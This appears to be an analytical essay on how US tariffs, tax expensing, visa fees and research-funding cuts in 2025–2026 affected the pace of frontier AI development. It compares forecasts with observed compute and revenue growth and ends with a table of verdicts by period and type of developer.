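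Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real research. He finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on benchmarks imply tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents complete inside the company. If he is right, people will remain important for longer than many forecasts suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as dependent on one another, so even a few that AI can't do could hold back the rest.

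As AI agents improve, laboratories increasingly need compute for work that employees used to do. Access to chips therefore matters more, and rules that keep ordinary programmers out of the country matter less, though keeping out people with unusual research judgment still matters. For a frontier laboratory in 2026, losing the data center exemption would probably have done more harm than the H-1B fee.

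### What the boom can and cannot show

The policies did not stop AI companies from growing quickly in 2025 and 2026. But much of the evidence for that growth is in dollars, which rise both when a company buys more chips and when chips become more expensive. Waugh's import figures also don't separate prices from volumes, as Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* points out. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, but it sells chips worldwide and earns more on each one when they are scarce.

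Physical measures are more useful. Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth rules out a severe hardware shortage caused by the tariffs, but not a small loss. When world chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a 3.6 percent loss equals two weeks of growth, which is too little to notice in quarterly figures.

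AI models also improved faster than most people expected. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected models to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030, but they reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

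Those forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without the policies of 2025. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and he gave too little weight to further acceleration. His errors were mainly about AI rather than tariffs or taxes. He also made many of his forecasts after August 2025, by which time most of the measures were in effect or Trump had announced them. An effect of nine days is also too small to detect with a forecast that is wrong by more than three years.

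The use of AI to develop AI may also hide the effects of policy. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of that speedup and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, according to a summary by Globaia. The study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public. Still, a speedup of that size would easily outweigh the effect of either the tariffs or the tax cut.

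This feedback was probably not yet strong enough to keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for that to happen, a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. They estimate the actual gain since early 2025 at about 9 percent, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think exaggerates it. If the feedback does become strong enough, a nine-day delay could stay the same length but matter more in a close race between two companies or countries, because models would improve more in that time.

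### Why the predicted slowdown of 2025 did not happen

In April 2025, days after Trump announced tariffs on nearly all imports, some journalists and analysts expected serious harm to AI. Axios' *Why tariffs are kryptonite to the AI business* predicted that growth in investment would "slow or vanish" and said a slowdown, or even a crash, had become much more likely. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in *How Trump's Tariffs Could Make AI Development More Expensive* that there was a "real risk" of losing ground to China. Stacy Rasgon, a chip analyst at Bernstein Research, worried more about a recession that would reduce advertising and leave the hyperscalers with less money.

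The most obvious reason these predictions failed is that Trump exempted servers from the tariffs on April 11. Rasgon had already noticed that most Nvidia servers seemed to come from Mexico and could enter tariff-free under a trade agreement. The tariffs therefore had a smaller direct effect than first appeared.

But the exemption can't be the whole explanation, because higher prices alone would not have caused a crash. A 10 percent tariff on the 80 percent of spending that is imported would have delayed compute by about 20 days. A large slowdown would have required investors to stop paying for data centers, and the forecasters expected a recession or fear of one to cause that. No recession came in 2025, and AI investment itself added strongly to US economic growth, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis data cited by the Cato Institute.

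The forecasters also underestimated demand for AI. Axios wrote that AI had not yet proved its broad business value, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue then grew much faster than expected. The price of a given level of AI was also falling about 40-fold a year, according to Epoch AI research cited by Perrigo, so a tariff of 10 or 20 percent on servers would hardly have affected customers.

Axios was right that Microsoft, Google, Apple and Meta had enough cash to survive a downturn. Three of those companies were also paying for many of the new data centers, so a slowdown was less likely than the rest of the article suggested. Axios was too pessimistic about the rest of the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic depended on outside investors and still raised enormous sums.

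AI companies never had to pay a large tariff on servers for long, so the failed predictions do not show that one would be harmless. Warnings like Miller's may have helped persuade Trump to exempt servers. Miller was right that companies could not plan around tariff rates that kept changing.

### The three verdicts

"Positive" here means only that AI develops faster. Some people in the industry hope it slows down, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

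The administration says its policies sped up frontier AI on balance, and it has a reasonable case. Congress restored in full an equipment tax write-off that was about to disappear. If companies spent all the extra cash on compute, they would gain 20 days, more than twice the nine they lost to tariffs. The law also helped companies that borrow heavily or spend a lot on research. Trump withdrew a rule that would have limited American data centers abroad, kept about 4 gigawatts of old power plants open, and spared AI from the worst of his tariffs, which other industries paid.

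This case depends on money being the main limit on scaling. Through most of 2025 and 2026, the largest companies were short of chips and power, and could have borrowed the cash that expensing gave them. The case gets stronger if lenders grow cautious. The offer of federal land and the removal of AI rules had also produced little by December 2026.

The best support for a **near-zero** net effect comes from Waugh's low tariff rate and from the Cato Institute, which reports that AI inputs enter the country almost entirely free of tariffs. Cato's own argument is that other industries would also benefit from such treatment. But it notes that almost every industry had this treatment before 2025, so the exemption mostly left AI companies where they had started. The remaining tariffs and the tax cut nearly cancel out, and both are tiny compared with fourfold growth. Local opposition may have been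 a bigger obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years, although they may have moved some of those projects elsewhere.

This verdict fits the largest laboratories through December 2026 better than the other two do. Its main weakness is that it counts only effects that have already appeared. A policy that reduces the number of researchers in 2031 counts as having no effect in 2026, even if it eventually does great harm.

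One view is that the policies together slowed frontier AI. Miller and Axios held this view in April 2025, and CCIA and CSIS make a similar argument about tariffs that Trump might still impose. It is most convincing for things that companies can't quickly buy. The number of new foreign students fell by 30 percent in two years. NSF made about 45 percent fewer new grants than usual in 2026, and the tax law could leave the country with 70 gigawatts less wind and solar capacity by 2030. These losses build up each year, while companies must eventually repay the cash from faster deductions. Uncertainty adds to the harm. A one-in-four chance of the tariff that would cause a 38-day delay is, on average, as harmful as all the tariffs in force in 2025.

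Disagreement over this verdict is mostly about the 2030s. Having fewer doctoral students and grants in 2026 could plausibly slow frontier AI then if people still supply the most important research ideas, but this is far from certain. If AI supplies most of those ideas, the loss would matter much less, and a shortage of power or chips would matter more. The Rundown AI reports that one OpenAI researcher told the company they had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

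### How the answer depends on the comparison

Compared with the policies of January 2025, the tariffs delayed companies by about a week, and expensing made up most of that time. The outcome looks like a gain if the baseline is instead the tariffs Trump announced on April 2. A 10 percent tariff on imported equipment would have delayed companies by about 20 days, and they actually lost about nine. The administration could therefore claim to have saved them 11 days, but only by taking credit for removing an obstacle it had created.

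Even the January baseline may overstate the tax law's benefit, because Congress might have restored full expensing under another president. In January 2024 the House voted 357 to 70 to restore it through 2025, but the bill failed in the Senate. If full expensing would have returned anyway, the measures Trump added slightly slowed frontier AI overall. They clearly slowed it compared with the best available policy, which would have combined full expensing with tariff-free equipment and easier visas for researchers, but nobody can say by how many days.

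The answer also differs by period and by who is developing the AI:

| | Through 2026 | 2027 to 2029 | 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US laboratories | Near zero | Depends on the chip tariff and power supply | Probably slower if people still lead research |
| US startups | Mixed: research deductions help, visa fees hurt | Slower if the proposed visa fees take effect | Probably slower, with fewer founders and graduates |
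| World frontier | Near zero | Slower if less investment in chips follows | Less harm than to the United States |

A startup without taxable profits gains little from faster deductions at first, and it can't easily pay a six-figure fee to hire an engineer. The same policies can therefore help Amazon and hurt a small company that rents Amazon's servers, though harm to startups affects frontier AI only indirectly.

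The world loses less AI progress than the United States does, because other countries can use many of the chips and researchers that American policy keeps out. Global progress slows only if the chips are never made, the researchers quit the field, or the chips and researchers end up where they contribute less.
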